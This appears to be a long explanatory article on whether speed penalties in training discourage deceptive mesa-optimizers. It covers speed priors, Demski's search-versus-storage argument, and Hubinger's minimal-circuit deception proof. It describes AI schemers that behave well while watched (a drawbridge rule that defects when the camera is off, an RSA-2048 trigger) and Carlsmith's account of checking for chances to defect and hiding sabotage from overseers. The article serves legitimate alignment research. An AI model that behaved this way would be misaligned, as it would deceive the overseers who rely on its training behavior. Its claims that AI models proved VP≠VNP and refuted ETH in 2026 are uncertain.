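# Speed penalties and learned search: does pressure to be fast reach the solutions an inner search finds?

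## Two levels of search and one charge for computation

A speed penalty penalizes a machine-learning model during training for the computation it uses. Engineers have reason to want one because, when two models give the same answers, the one that does less computation is cheaper to run. AI safety researchers became interested because a model that hides its own goals needs more computation than one that simply does its task, so a speed penalty might make training less likely to produce such models. However, a trained model can solve its tasks by running a search of its own. The penalty then applies to the combined computation of the search and the solution it finds, and a fast run overall does not guarantee that the solution itself is fast.

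### The outer learner, the inner search and the found solution

A training procedure, called the outer learner, sets a neural network's parameters. It is usually gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments, each meant to lower a measured error. The procedure moves through the possible settings and ends at one that performs well. The resulting model may be only a large set of tuned rules of thumb, but it can also be one that runs a search of its own.

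*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms usually used for that case. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Good results alone do not make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching. A learned model that is an optimizer is called a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta"), and its objective can differ from the one the outer learner used to select it.

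The inner search is the process inside the model that looks through candidates and picks one. The candidate it picks, which could be a program, a policy or a predictor, is the found solution, and this then produces the output. For example, a model given twenty labelled photographs and asked to label a new one might fit a small classifier to the twenty and apply it to the new photograph. Fitting the classifier is the inner search, and the classifier is the found solution.

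Pressure on a learner to be fast need not make the solutions found by its inner search fast. Suppose a fire warden tells visitors, one at a time, to get out of a house as fast as they can, and keeps the visitor with the best time. A single stopwatch, started at the word "go", times both the thinking and the walking. One visitor thinks for 3 seconds, remembers the front door and walks for 20. Another spends 30 seconds comparing the hallway, the kitchen door and the ground-floor windows, and finds a route that takes only 16. Their totals are 23 and 46 seconds, so the warden keeps the first visitor, whose route takes longer. The warden corresponds to the outer learner, the visitor's thinking to the inner search, and the route to the solution it finds.

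### Simplicity priors and speed priors

A prior is the weighting a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees any data. Writers on AI safety also use the word for a training process's tendency to favor one kind of model over another that performs equally well. The two priors that matter here assign weights to programs.

A simplicity prior gives a program p the weight 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. The formula goes back to Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s. The weight is the chance that random bits fed to a universal computer spell out p, which halves with every bit of p's length. It doesn't depend on running time, so a program that needs a billion years to print its answer gets the same weight as one of the same length that needs a second. Nobody can compute the resulting prior exactly.

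In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a computable alternative, the speed prior. It rests on a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase i, every program of at most i bits gets 2^(i−|p|) steps, so each extra bit of length halves a program's allowance. The prior of a string x is

S(x) = Σ_i 2^(−i) · Σ_p 2^(−|p|),

where the second sum covers the programs that print x within phase i. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant that is easier to read:

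S_Kt(x) = Σ_p 2^(−|p|) / t(p,x),

where the sum covers all programs that print x, and t(p,x) is the number of steps that p takes to do so. Each program's weight is 2^(−length) divided by its running time. Put as a cost, that is length plus the base-2 logarithm of time, which makes one bit of length worth one doubling of speed.

Suppose one program is 300 bits long and runs for 1,000,000 steps, while a second is 310 bits long and runs for 1,000 steps. The second program's extra 10 bits divide its weight by 2^10 = 1,024, but it is 1,000 times faster, which multiplies its weight by 1,000. It ends up with about 98% of the first program's weight. Under a simplicity prior, the first program would have 1,024 times the weight of the second.

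The trade-off between program length and running time depends on which speed prior one means. Filan and colleagues proved that Schmidhuber's original behaves, up to a constant factor, like 2^(−2|p|) / t(p,x), where |p| is the program's length and t(p,x) is its running time. Length counts twice because a longer program gets a smaller allowance of computation, so it finishes in a later phase with a lower weight, and that weight is then multiplied by 2^(−|p|). A program ten bits longer would have to run about a million times faster to get the same weight. Schmidhuber's subject was prediction, and safety researchers have since used the name more loosely. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger uses "the speed prior" for a class of weightings that penalize computation in some way.

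The measure of speed also depends on the type of machine. For a Turing machine, an idealized computer that performs one small operation at a time, the measure is the number of steps, either averaged over inputs or for the worst input. For a circuit, a fixed network of logic gates without loops, it is either the total number of gates or the length of the longest path from an input to an output. The minimal circuit for a task is the one with the fewest gates that reaches a required level of performance.

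These measures can give very different results. A lookup table stores an answer for each case instead of working it out. On a machine with fast memory it may need only a few steps per question, but as a circuit it needs more gates for every case it covers. Hubinger also points out that a gate count is itself a kind of description length, so minimizing gates already favors simplicity to some extent. Step counts have no such built-in preference, and because infinitely many programs can share the same short running time, their weights add up to a finite total only if a length term is added.

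Neural networks have only rough counterparts to all this. Paul Colognese's *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) describes several ways to impose a speed penalty in training. One is to start with a small network and enlarge it only when it fails. Another is to let a network run repeatedly on its own output and penalize each pass. A third is to attach extra outputs to the early layers and reward the network for answering from them.

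### Why a charge on computation might discourage deception

A deceptive model here is one that performs well in training so that it will be selected, but would pursue other goals elsewhere. Simplicity priors seem to favor such models, and Hubinger explains why in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). Many short programs combine a powerful search with a very simple goal, most simple goals are not the ones the designers intended, and a capable enough searcher can work out that it should behave well until training is over. The program is short because it derives its good behavior instead of storing it, but deriving it takes time.

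The hope is that a speed penalty makes this a disadvantage for the deceptive model. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the intuition in terms of circuits in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018), where "daemon" is an older word for roughly what was later called a mesa-optimizer. If a circuit contains complex reasoning about the question "Should I predict well?", some smaller circuit can skip the reasoning and go straight to "yes". The smaller circuit solves the task equally well, but without the reasoning that might one day have led to "no". Christiano labelled the post "very informal" and offered no proof.

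Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes the extra reasoning that deception requires. A deceptive model first has to work out that doing well in training serves its distant goal. It then has to keep checking whether the moment to defect has come, which Carlsmith thinks is harder than the initial decision where humans monitor closely and set traps. If it also sabotages its overseers in the meantime, it has to hide the sabotage. He roughly estimates that the initial decision alone takes about 0.1% of a model's computation, based on ten steps of reasoning in a network that performs up to 10,000 in sequence. He guessed that even this small amount of extra computation outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, which he thought would reduce the parameters needed by no more than 0.0001%, but he allowed that both effects could be negligible next to other influences on training.

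A saving of that size matters only if it lowers the penalty, and Colognese distinguishes between penalizing average computation and penalizing the maximum. Suppose four tasks need 10, 20, 30 and 100 steps, and a deceptive model spends 15 additional steps plotting on each of the three easy ones. Its maximum is still 100, the same as an honest model's, but its average rises from 40 steps to about 51. So only a penalty on the average discourages plotting on easy tasks.

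All of this assumes that the model the outer learner selects does the task itself. If the model instead runs an inner search, the penalty selects the searcher, which then selects a solution by whatever criterion it uses. Hubinger's 2019 post argues that even a minimal circuit can contain an unsafe search for this reason, and calls the missing property "forwarding the guarantee". A prior forwards the guarantee if a model selected under it uses the same prior in its own inner search. The warden's stopwatch does not do this, because it selects for short total times, while the winning visitor chose a route by how readily it came to mind. If inner searches also settle on whatever is easiest to find, they may well settle on short programs, and the problem with simplicity priors would recur there.

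### Where the found solution runs

How much of the charge lands on the found solution depends on where that solution does its work.

The inner search can run inside the computation that the penalty covers. The photograph-labelling model, for example, fits its classifier and applies it in a single run. The penalty then counts both the computation used to find the classifier and the computation used to run it. A search that tries many candidates will usually take far more computation than one use of the winner (a 2022 breakdown of the computation used in search makes this point precisely). A faster classifier is therefore worth having only if finding it takes less computation than it saves.

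A solution the model finds can also run outside the computation that the penalty counts. When a coding model writes a program that then runs on another machine, the penalty counts the work of writing the program but not its running time. In the house, this is like the warden timing a visitor on sketching an escape plan for other people to follow. The quickest sketch shows the first route that comes to mind, however long the walk. Speed pressure on the model gives no reason to expect fast code here, and may even work against it, because fast code often takes longer to devise. The pressure for fast code has to come from the task, for instance from a training score that includes how quickly the finished program runs.

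A model with memory can search once, store the solution it found and run it on many later occasions. The number of runs per search is the solution's reuse. Schmidhuber (2004) built this into the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which takes on one task after another and exploits its solutions to earlier tasks wherever it can. Hubinger and colleagues note that a recurrent network, which passes information from one time step to the next, can also keep intermediate results and so spread a long computation over many steps. If the visitor moves into the house, the careful comparison of routes takes 27 seconds longer than the quick glance but saves 4 seconds on every exit, so it saves time overall by the seventh exit. If the penalty covers all the later runs, heavy reuse makes it worthwhile for the inner search to look for a fast solution.

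Storage also weakens the hope that a speed penalty will discourage deception, however, because a deceptive model can store conclusions as well as methods. Hubinger observes that once the model has worked out what training rewards and stored the answer, it is penalized only for the computation needed to look it up. Carlsmith adds that the check for a chance to defect is harder to store than the decision to behave, because the situation keeps changing. He also suggests that training might fix the stored conclusion in place and discard the goals that led to it, leaving a model that still behaves well but no longer does so to serve those goals.

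Whether a speed penalty can make trained models safer therefore depends first on whether pressure for speed still favors models that search over models with the answers built in. If a model does search, the penalty's effect on safety also depends on the conditions under which that pressure affects the solutions the search finds.

The second question matters little if speed pressure always removes the search, and Hubinger and colleagues suspected that it tends to. They illustrate the opposite pressure, toward short programs, with a long maze. A general maze-solver is a shorter program than a list of every turn, so a penalty on length favors the solver even when training contains only that one maze. A penalty on time should favor the list, since its turns are already worked out. But the list is useless in any other maze, and they also expect search to have more of an advantage as tasks become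 more varied, because a model that searches can focus all its effort on the current case, while the outer learner has to spread its tuning over every case that might come up.

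## 2018: the first arguments that a fast solution has no need to search

Hubinger and colleagues took up a suspicion that Paul Christiano had raised a year earlier. In *Open question*, Christiano imagines searching for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past, then using it to predict the future. The search may find a "daemon", a learned optimizer that predicts well only because the search keeps good predictors. Christiano was fairly sure that this is a real problem for Solomonoff's method, which does not penalize computation, but suspected that it disappears if one selects only for computational efficiency.

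### Can the smallest circuit be a daemon?

Christiano posed the question formally for circuits, asking whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. The problem might be to predict Christiano's own behavior to some level of accuracy. One reason to expect that the smallest circuit is not a daemon is that a smaller circuit could skip the daemon's reasoning about whether to cooperate. Christiano also suggested that a daemon that solves the problem must contain the useful computation as a smaller circuit. That smaller circuit would solve the problem by itself, so the daemon could not have been the smallest.

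But the parts may be too tangled to separate. In the extreme case, the daemon is cryptographically obfuscated, so its wiring is too scrambled for any efficient procedure to pick out the useful part. A proof would then have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to build it, and Christiano noted that this rules out most of the obvious strategies.

Christiano didn't think the question mattered much for its own sake, because almost every realistic learning procedure also strongly favors simplicity. Neural networks, for example, often reuse the same parameters in many places. Christiano hoped that a question with such a strong intuitive answer would force people to develop better concepts. Rohin Shah, who summarized the post in *The Alignment Newsletter #6* (2018), was still unsure what to think about daemons. Shah thought they were unlikely in the neural networks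 of the time but possible in larger ones, and added that most current research would not help because the problem comes from the training process, not the training signal.

Commenters under Christiano's post had trouble even stating what a theorem would claim. One tried defining a circuit with a daemon as one that does more optimization than the problem requires, but found a counterexample in the task of predicting a strong chess player whose moves are random 5% of the time. No circuit can foresee the random moves, so the smallest good predictor leaves them out and plays at full strength. Its moves then serve the player's goal better than the player's own moves do, so it counts as a daemon under the definition although it contains nothing superfluous.

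One participant replied that a theorem would probably have to assume a "generic" problem with no goal-seekers built in, and didn't expect anyone to define a daemon cleanly and then produce a proof. Another agreed, and gave a more drastic example of what happens without that assumption. The example was the smallest circuit that accepts a description of any Turing machine and prints the first 10^100 stages of its run. If that machine simulates a human being, the circuit simulates someone with goals, so a minimal circuit can contain an agent simply because the problem does.

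Both examples also show a limit of the original intuition, which counts only against reasoning that contributes nothing to the task, such as deliberating over whether to cooperate. Christiano's argument does not rule out a search that helps solve the problem enough to justify the gates it uses.

### Demski's argument: storing the answer costs no more than finding it

Abram Demski's *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (July 2018) focuses on the search itself. Demski uses the speed prior over programs, which penalizes one extra bit of length as much as a doubling of running time, and considers this a harder case than circuits. A program can run one short test repeatedly, but a circuit has no loops, so an obvious brute-force circuit needs a separate copy of its test for every candidate.

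Demski starts from what looks like the worst case, that intelligence is nothing but search. Suppose the answer to a problem is one of 2^k candidates. A program that tries them all takes about 2^k steps, and the time penalty is the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, so its penalty is k bits. A program that contains the answer needs k bits to store it, so the two programs get the same total penalty.

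If a program stores j bits that narrow the search, 2^(k−j) candidates remain. The penalty is j bits for length plus k−j bits for time, so the total is still k bits. The table shows the penalties for k = 20, assuming one step per candidate and leaving out any code the programs share. Its last column uses Schmidhuber's original prior, in which length counts twice, as Filan and colleagues proved.

| Program | Stored bits | Steps | Cost in bits | Cost if length counts twice |
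|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the whole answer | 20 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| Stores 8 bits, searches for the rest | 8 | 4,096 | 20 | 28 |
| Searches for everything | 0 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 20 |

A real search program also has to contain its loop and its test. If those take 50 bits, and each test takes 100 steps (another 6.6 bits of time), the search program totals about 77 bits, compared with 20 for the stored answer. Demski therefore concluded that a searching agent gets at most as much weight as the answer it would have found. The outer learner has already done the search, so the model can store the result.

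Under Schmidhuber's prior, the same search program has a penalty of about 127 bits at k = 20, compared with 40 for storing the answer, so the prior still favors storing. But each further bit of answer adds two bits to the penalty for storing and only one to the penalty for searching, so searching has the lower penalty from k = 107. The search would then need more than 10^34 steps, so this reversal matters in theory but hardly matters for any model that could be run.

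### The assumption about smart search

The argument assumes that a search can save time only in exchange for stored knowledge, bit for bit. Demski called this assumption "very fake" and said that someone who knew more complexity theory might be able to explain why it was bad. It has some appeal because k bits can single out one item among 2^k. On this view, people think quickly because evolution has stored a lot of advice in their genes.

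One commenter checked that picture against the size of the genome, about 4 billion bits. Human history contains perhaps 10^36 neuron firings, which add only 120 bits of search. Yet human writing seems to contain far more than 4 billion bits of optimization. If 99% of the characters in a terabyte of text were set at random, nobody could choose the remaining 1% so that the whole made sense. Another commenter answered that the advice could be a short program, such as a learning algorithm. Twenty gigabytes of the letter "a" would almost never arise by chance, but a few bits are enough to specify them. This explains how the genome could be large enough, but it contradicts the assumption, because a short program would then produce more order than its length should allow.

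The last reply under the post makes the same point with Gaussian elimination, an algorithm for solving systems of linear equations. If a system has n unknowns, each either 0 or 1, and uses arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, brute force tries up to 2^n combinations. Gaussian elimination uses one equation to remove an unknown from the other equations and repeats this until the answer can be read off. This takes on the order of n^3 operations, the figure given in SIAM News' *The Smart Money's on Numerical Analysts* (2012), and the program is the same length for every n.

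With 20 unknowns, elimination takes about 8,000 operations, while brute force has about a million candidates to check. With 300 unknowns, storing the answer adds 300 bits of program length, and brute force adds 300 bits for running time. Elimination takes 27 million operations, which add about 25 bits. Even if the elimination program is 200 bits long, its total is about 225 bits, which is less than the 300 needed to store the answer.

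### What survives, and for which problems

The commenter allowed that the assumption is more plausible for NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. But if intelligence were like that, any intelligent agent would need an enormous description, and no method of building one would beat brute force. The commenter thought this a bad model of intelligence, and later progress supports that doubt. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI have each proved the VP≠VNP conjecture, which researchers had regarded since the 1970s as a "warmup" to P≠NP (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

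P≠NP, the claim that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly, was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). If the claim were false, short programs could quickly find any answer that is quick to check, and storing a long answer would always be the worse option.

Even without that, the exact exchange fails for a standard NP-hard problem. In 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each of n variables so that a list of three-part conditions holds. The Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999 held that the time needed must grow exponentially with n. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. In Demski's terms, the penalty for searching can therefore be less than any chosen fraction of n bits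 once n is large enough. However, Anthropic's algorithm is faster than brute force only above 10^10000 variables.

So the argument holds where a problem has one fixed answer and no structure that a short program could exploit. For example, a model that must open one particular combination lock does best if it already contains the combination.

Demski had anticipated part of the objection, noting that many fast algorithms exist and that some look a little like agents. The fake assumption was that none of them is intelligent in a worrying way. Gaussian elimination disproves the general exchange rate, but it isn't a schemer, so everything dangerous could still resemble the lock. Demski thought it more likely, and worse, that there are kinds of intelligence besides search and that nobody knows them all. A learned agent could then be smarter than the process that found it, and pressure to solve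 problems efficiently would favor such agents.

### Many tasks, and search as compression

The trade-off also changes when there are many answers to store. Suppose a model must solve 1,000 mazes, each with its own 20-bit route. Storing the routes takes 20,000 bits. Searching for them means testing about a billion candidates, which adds 30 bits for time to the 57 bits for the loop and the test. The search therefore has a far lower total, 87 bits, even though the prior penalizes its running time.

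Hubinger and colleagues built a small model around this dependence on the number of tasks. They measure optimization in halvings of the space of possibilities, so Demski's k-bit answer takes k bits of it. The outer learner has P bits to spend on N kinds of task, each of which needs a different policy. It can spend f(x) bits on giving the model the ability to do x bits of searching per run, and it spreads what remains over the tasks. Each task then receives

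(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and the outer learner picks the x that makes this largest.

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 10 bits to install. With 5 tasks, each task gets a total of 200 − x bits, so the best model does no searching. With 20 tasks, each gets 50 + x/2, so the best model searches as much as it can. The switch comes at 10 tasks, where each bit of search adds one bit per task but takes one bit per task to install. A limit on running time caps x. If the model has time to check only a million candidates per run, x stops at 20 and each of the 20 tasks gets 60 bits instead of the 100 that unlimited search would give. The paper calls this a toy model with questionable simplifications, including the assumption that the number of bits needed to install search doesn't depend on how many tasks there are.

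Search helps with some tasks and not others. A program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following a few rules, so search adds nothing. For chess, Go and shogi, the best programs in 2019 used a tree search that engineers wrote by hand. Hubinger and colleagues thought that most models of the time would do better with tuned rules of thumb than with search, because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it.

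Unlike a speed penalty, a preference for short descriptions favors mesa-optimizers, because their parameters have to encode only how to search for a policy, not the policy itself. In chess, for example, a single strategy, tree search guided by rules of thumb, covers an immense number of positions. Random noise has no such regularity, so a classifier trained on it can't be compressed in this way. Ordinary training favors short descriptions through explicit penalties on parameters, shared weights, limited model size, and the tendency of neural networks to fit simple functions even without an explicit penalty.

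Hubinger and colleagues describe an inner search as work that the outer learner delegates. The outer learner does its own share once, during training, but a model that searches spends time searching on every run. A time penalty therefore favors work done in advance, although Hubinger later objected in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a strong enough penalty yields only a lookup table.

From this they conjectured, speculatively by their own account, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. This goes further than Christiano's suspicion because it rules out every inner search, not only those with hostile aims. The circuit that simulates any Turing machine was already hard to reconcile with the conjecture, and within three months Hubinger had argued that even a minimal circuit can contain an unsafe search.

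## 2019: the argument that a minimal circuit can contain an unsafe search

Hubinger reached this conclusion by considering tasks that themselves require learning. If a model has to label a photograph from twenty labelled examples, and the examples are new every time, it has to learn something from them during the run. A circuit could do this with no wasted gates and still learn the wrong thing.

Hubinger set out the argument in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, which came out of research at OpenAI with Christiano as mentor. The wider question was whether a training process could have built-in biases that make it much more likely to produce an aligned model, one that pursues the goals its designers intended, than a misaligned one. Researchers can test today's penalties by experiment, but this won't reveal problems that appear only in much more capable systems. Hubinger therefore imagined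 a perfectly capable outer learner that always finds the smallest possible circuit. Hubinger noted that this approach misses problems that appear only while capabilities are weaker.

### Two premises about natural tasks

The argument has two premises. The search premise is that for some set of natural tasks, the minimal circuit first searches for a good policy (a rule that picks an action in every situation) and then runs it. The deception premise is that on at least one task, the policy the search returns is deceptive. Hubinger concludes that if both premises are true, there is a single natural task whose minimal circuit behaves deceptively.

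Hubinger supports the search premise by noting that engineers use machine learning to classify images according to some training data, so it seems plausible that the fastest way to solve every task of that form is also some kind of machine learning. One commenter objected that a fast program would simply contain the finished policy. The search premise has been the most disputed part of the argument ever since.

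The deception premise builds on the case against simplicity priors. If the circuit searches for simple programs that do well on the examples, and the simplest such programs are schemers with goals of their own, the search will return a schemer. Hubinger uses "deceptive" broadly here, for any model that generalizes so badly outside training that it fails in a malign way, whatever reasoning led to the failure.

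### How the proof works

Hubinger describes each task as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a task that unfolds in steps. At each step the agent sees the current state and picks an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state. "Markov" means that the odds of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. A task has five parts:

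T = (X, A, p, P, r)

X is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The probability that the task starts in state x is p(x), and P(x′ | x, a) is the probability that action a in state x leads to state x′. The reward for that action is r(a | x). A policy π assigns an action to every state, and V_T(π) is its expected return, the average total reward from following it. V_T(π | x) is the expected return when the task starts in state x.

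In a photograph-labelling task, the state contains the labelled examples as well as the new photograph, the action is a label, and the task ends after one step. All the learning therefore has to happen inside the circuit, between reading the state and giving the label.

The proof uses a yes-or-no test for deception, C(π, x), which is true if policy π behaves deceptively in state x. A policy is deceptive on a task if the test is true in at least one of the task's states.

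Now take a set of N tasks, and let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average return over the set reaches some required level B:

(1/N) · Σ_T V_T(π_learn) ≥ B.

By the search premise, π_learn finds a policy for each task and runs it. By the deception premise, the policy it finds for some task T_bad is deceptive. Because π_learn runs that policy, C(π_learn, x) is true for some state x of T_bad.

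The next step combines the N tasks into one large task, U. Its set of states is the disjoint union of the original sets, which means that it contains every state of every task and keeps them apart even where two tasks have states that look alike. Each state keeps the actions and rewards of the task it came from. Transitions within a task keep their old probabilities, and transitions between tasks have probability zero, so a run that starts in one task stays in it. The starting state comes from a task drawn at random, which gives each state x of task T the probability

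p_U(x) = p_T(x) / N.

The expected return on U is the average over these starting states:

V_U(π) = Σ_T Σ_x (p_T(x) / N) · V_T(π | x) = (1/N) · Σ_T V_T(π).

The second equality holds because V_T(π) is defined as the sum of p_T(x) · V_T(π | x) over a task's states. (Hubinger writes integrals, which also cover tasks with a continuous range of states.) The return on the single task U therefore equals the average return on the set, so the same circuits reach B on both, and the smallest of them is the same. The minimal circuit for U is therefore π_learn, which behaves deceptively in one of U's states, so U is a single task with a deceptive minimal circuit.

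### The proof with three small tasks

Each task in this example takes one step, and a correct action earns 1 point. The first task is to label birds and has two equally likely starting states. The second is to label leaves and has four. In the third, the circuit reads a log of a bridge keeper's past decisions and has to raise or lower a drawbridge as the keeper would. This task also has four starting states, and the supervisor's camera is off in one of them.

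Suppose the smallest circuit that averages at least 0.91 works by searching for a short rule that fits the examples. On the drawbridge task, it finds a rule that copies the keeper when the camera is on and serves some other goal when the camera is off. With ten cases, a real minimal circuit would presumably just store the answers, so this example only illustrates the arithmetic.

| Task | Starting states | Chance of each state in the combined task | Correct actions | Return on the task |
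|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2 | 1/6 | 2 | 1 |
| Leaves | 4 | 1/12 | 4 | 1 |
| Drawbridge | 4 | 1/12 | 3 | 0.75 |

The average of the three returns is 2.75/3, or about 0.917. The circuit earns the same return in the combined task, where the calculation is 2 × 1/6 + 4 × 1/12 + 3 × 1/12 = 11/12. If the combined task gave all ten states the same probability, instead of giving each of the three tasks an equal chance, the circuit would earn only 0.9, below the required 0.91.

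The circuit also passes because the required average of 0.91 allows a loss of 0.09, and the drawbridge failure lowers the average by about 0.083. With a requirement of 1, the circuit would fail. But a stricter requirement helps only with states that the task reaches. If the camera never failed during training, the starting state with the camera off would have probability zero, and the deceptive rule would get a perfect score.

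A commenter asked how such a failure differs from an ordinary failure to generalize. Hubinger agreed that it is one kind of failure to generalize, but pointed out that a model can perform perfectly on any training data anyone can generate and still behave catastrophically on other inputs. Hubinger gave a more extreme case, in which a deceptive model behaves perfectly until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody is known to have factored it. The proof allows for this, since a policy counts as deceptive if the test is true in any state, however unlikely.

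### Does the bad task have to be in the original set?

The formal argument in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* assumes only that some task T_bad exists on which π_learn runs a deceptive policy. But the last step is to find a deceptive state among the tasks in the original set, so the proof works only if T_bad is one of them. In the informal overview, Hubinger instead suggests starting with a set of tasks that require search and then including one on which the search goes wrong. The two versions are not equivalent, because adding a task changes which circuits qualify.

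Suppose the original set contains only birds and leaves, and π_learn labels both perfectly. Adding the drawbridge lowers π_learn's average to 0.917. If the requirement is 0.95, π_learn no longer qualifies, and some other circuit becomes the minimal one, possibly the old circuit with extra gates to label the drawbridge correctly.

π_learn still meets a requirement of 0.91, but it may no longer be the smallest circuit that does. A smaller circuit might get every bird right, three of the four leaves and all four drawbridge states. Its average on the original two tasks would be 0.875, which is too low, but adding the drawbridge would raise it to 0.917, which is enough. This circuit would replace π_learn as the minimal one, and it would operate the drawbridge as intended.

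Hubinger expected the combined task to force the minimal circuit to use the same search as before. That is more plausible for a large and varied set of tasks, where one extra task hardly changes the average. Treating T_bad differently also takes extra gates, so a patched version of π_learn can't replace the original as long as the original still qualifies. But neither point rules out a smaller circuit of a different design. The simplest repair is to include T_bad in the set from the start, but then the search premise must hold for that larger set.

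### What the proof doesn't use

A commenter observed that the proof doesn't depend on the word "deceptive", since it uses no property of C, which could be any yes-or-no test of a policy in a state. If C were true whenever the policy outputs "sparrow", the same steps would show that a circuit that outputs "sparrow" on one of the tasks also does so on the combined task.

The proof depends on the words "at least one state". A circuit that makes a mistake somewhere on the bird task also makes that mistake somewhere on the combined task, but a circuit that is right in every state of the bird task may still be wrong about the drawbridge. So safety on one task doesn't guarantee safety on the combined task.

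The same commenter noticed that the proof doesn't use the assumption that the circuit searches. It needs only a circuit that is minimal for the average requirement and deceptive on one task. A lookup table with one deceptive entry would meet these conditions, and so would a circuit that reproduced a searching agent's choices without searching.

The proof does not depend on ranking circuits by their number of gates. If the same circuits qualify for the set and for the combined task, any fixed ranking will pick the same circuit for both. Each step would still hold if "smallest circuit" were replaced with "shortest program", so the proof by itself shows nothing about speed in particular. Speed matters only to the premises, which are claims about what the smallest circuits do.

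The proof requires the circuit to receive the same input in the combined task as in the original set of tasks. Suppose two tasks use the same photograph and the same examples, but the correct output is the species in one and the color in the other. The disjoint union keeps these states apart, in effect by attaching a task label to each. If the circuit receives that label only in the combined task, it has extra information there, and a different circuit might be the smallest. This restriction is minor for learning tasks, since the examples usually reveal what the task is.

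### Two equivalent questions

The commenter restated the result without the details about search: if there is a set of tasks whose minimal circuit is deceptive on at least one of them, there is also a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive. The converse is trivial because a single task is a set with one member. Whether such a set exists and whether such a task exists are therefore equivalent open problems, and the commenter wondered which other questions about minimal circuits might be equivalent to them.

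Hubinger agreed that the proof could be much more general and that this was worth exploring, but would be far less confident that the assumptions hold in other situations. The details about search are there to explain why a minimal circuit might behave deceptively on one of its tasks.

That explanation is needed because an answer to either question means little unless the tasks are natural. If any task is allowed, one can reward the behavior that C tests for, and the smallest circuit that earns the reward will be deceptive. Commenters on Christiano's post had discussed a similar case, in which the minimal circuit simulates an agent because its problem contains one. The word "natural" is meant to exclude such examples, but Hubinger doesn't define it.

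Hubinger argues that the combined task is natural because it requires only an environment varied enough to include some learning problems. This seems reasonable: a large collection of human writing, for instance, contains translations, puzzles with worked examples and lists to continue, and a model that predicts the next word has to deal with all of them. But Hubinger also says that his example does not carry over straightforwardly to actual machine-learning systems.

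The case against simplicity priors doesn't give the deception premise enough support, because it concerns short programs that can use vast amounts of computation to work out how to behave. A policy found inside a minimal circuit can use only the gates that the circuit contains for running policies. If the tasks need a thousand gates for that, a schemer that needs a million won't fit. So the premise holds only if some task is hard enough that the circuit needs many gates for running policies anyway, and some schemer is small enough to run on them. Hubinger's argument includes no estimate of either size.

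### Why the guarantee stops at the first level

Hubinger thinks the minimal circuit is, in a sense, working correctly. It searches for a policy that solves the problem and runs the one it finds, but on some inputs the easiest policy to find may be deceptive. The problem comes from the outer learner, which selected for a small circuit without favoring one that searches for small circuits.

Selecting for a small circuit doesn't automatically produce a search that selects for small policies, because a circuit's gates are all in place before any input arrives. Suppose 9,000 gates carry out the search and another 1,000 run whatever policy it returns. If the search returns a policy for the drawbridge that needs only 200 of those 1,000, the circuit still has 10,000 gates. Smaller policies save gates only if the whole running part can shrink, which requires the search to return small policies on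 every task. If that reduced the running part to 200 gates, it would save 800, so a preference for small policies would be worth building into the search only if it took fewer than 800 extra gates.

Hubinger describes the argument as a reduction, which in mathematics means showing that one question depends on another. Whether minimal circuits are safe depends on whether fast training procedures are safe, since a minimal circuit may contain one. Even if the fastest model that does no learning of its own is safe, a model that learns might find an unsafe one.

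Hubinger also suggests that if real-world data mostly follow a simplicity prior, so that simple patterns are more common than complicated ones, then a fast training procedure must favor simple models somewhat to predict well. The safety of minimal circuits would then depend on the safety of simplicity priors, which a speed penalty was supposed to replace. For this argument to work, though, the preference for simple models has to be strong enough for the search to choose a schemer over an honest policy that also fits the examples.

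In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with the usual danger, a learned objective that differs from the one used in training. The circuit in the drawbridge example has the objective its designers wanted, which is to find a rule that matches the keeper's decisions. It fails because of the rule its search happens to return. Hubinger drew this distinction in a footnote, noting that the learned search process might itself be a problem.

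*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines a mesa-optimizer as the whole network, but people often picture a small agent inside the network, which makes the distinction easy to lose. Hubinger quoted the definition to correct a commenter who had described a mesa-optimizer as a planning system that develops within a larger model. In the minimal-circuit argument, then, the mesa-optimizer is π_learn, and the deceptive policy is something π_learn finds. That policy may also be an optimizer, with an objective that neither the outer learner nor π_learn was searching for.

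Hubinger thought that a measure that made the circuit search only among minimal circuits might defeat the counterexample, but left open what that measure would be. Christiano returned to this problem in 2021. Hubinger concluded that a penalty on computation might still be part of a solution but could not be all of it.

### Learning that nobody set as a task

Hubinger cited *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) as a reason to think that models could learn during a run even if engineers didn't train them to, so avoiding such training wouldn't be enough to prevent the problem. In meta-learning, training on many tasks produces a model that can learn a new one from experience. The paper, a DeepMind technical report, reviews a version in which the model uses its memory of past experience to adapt to any task within a target class.

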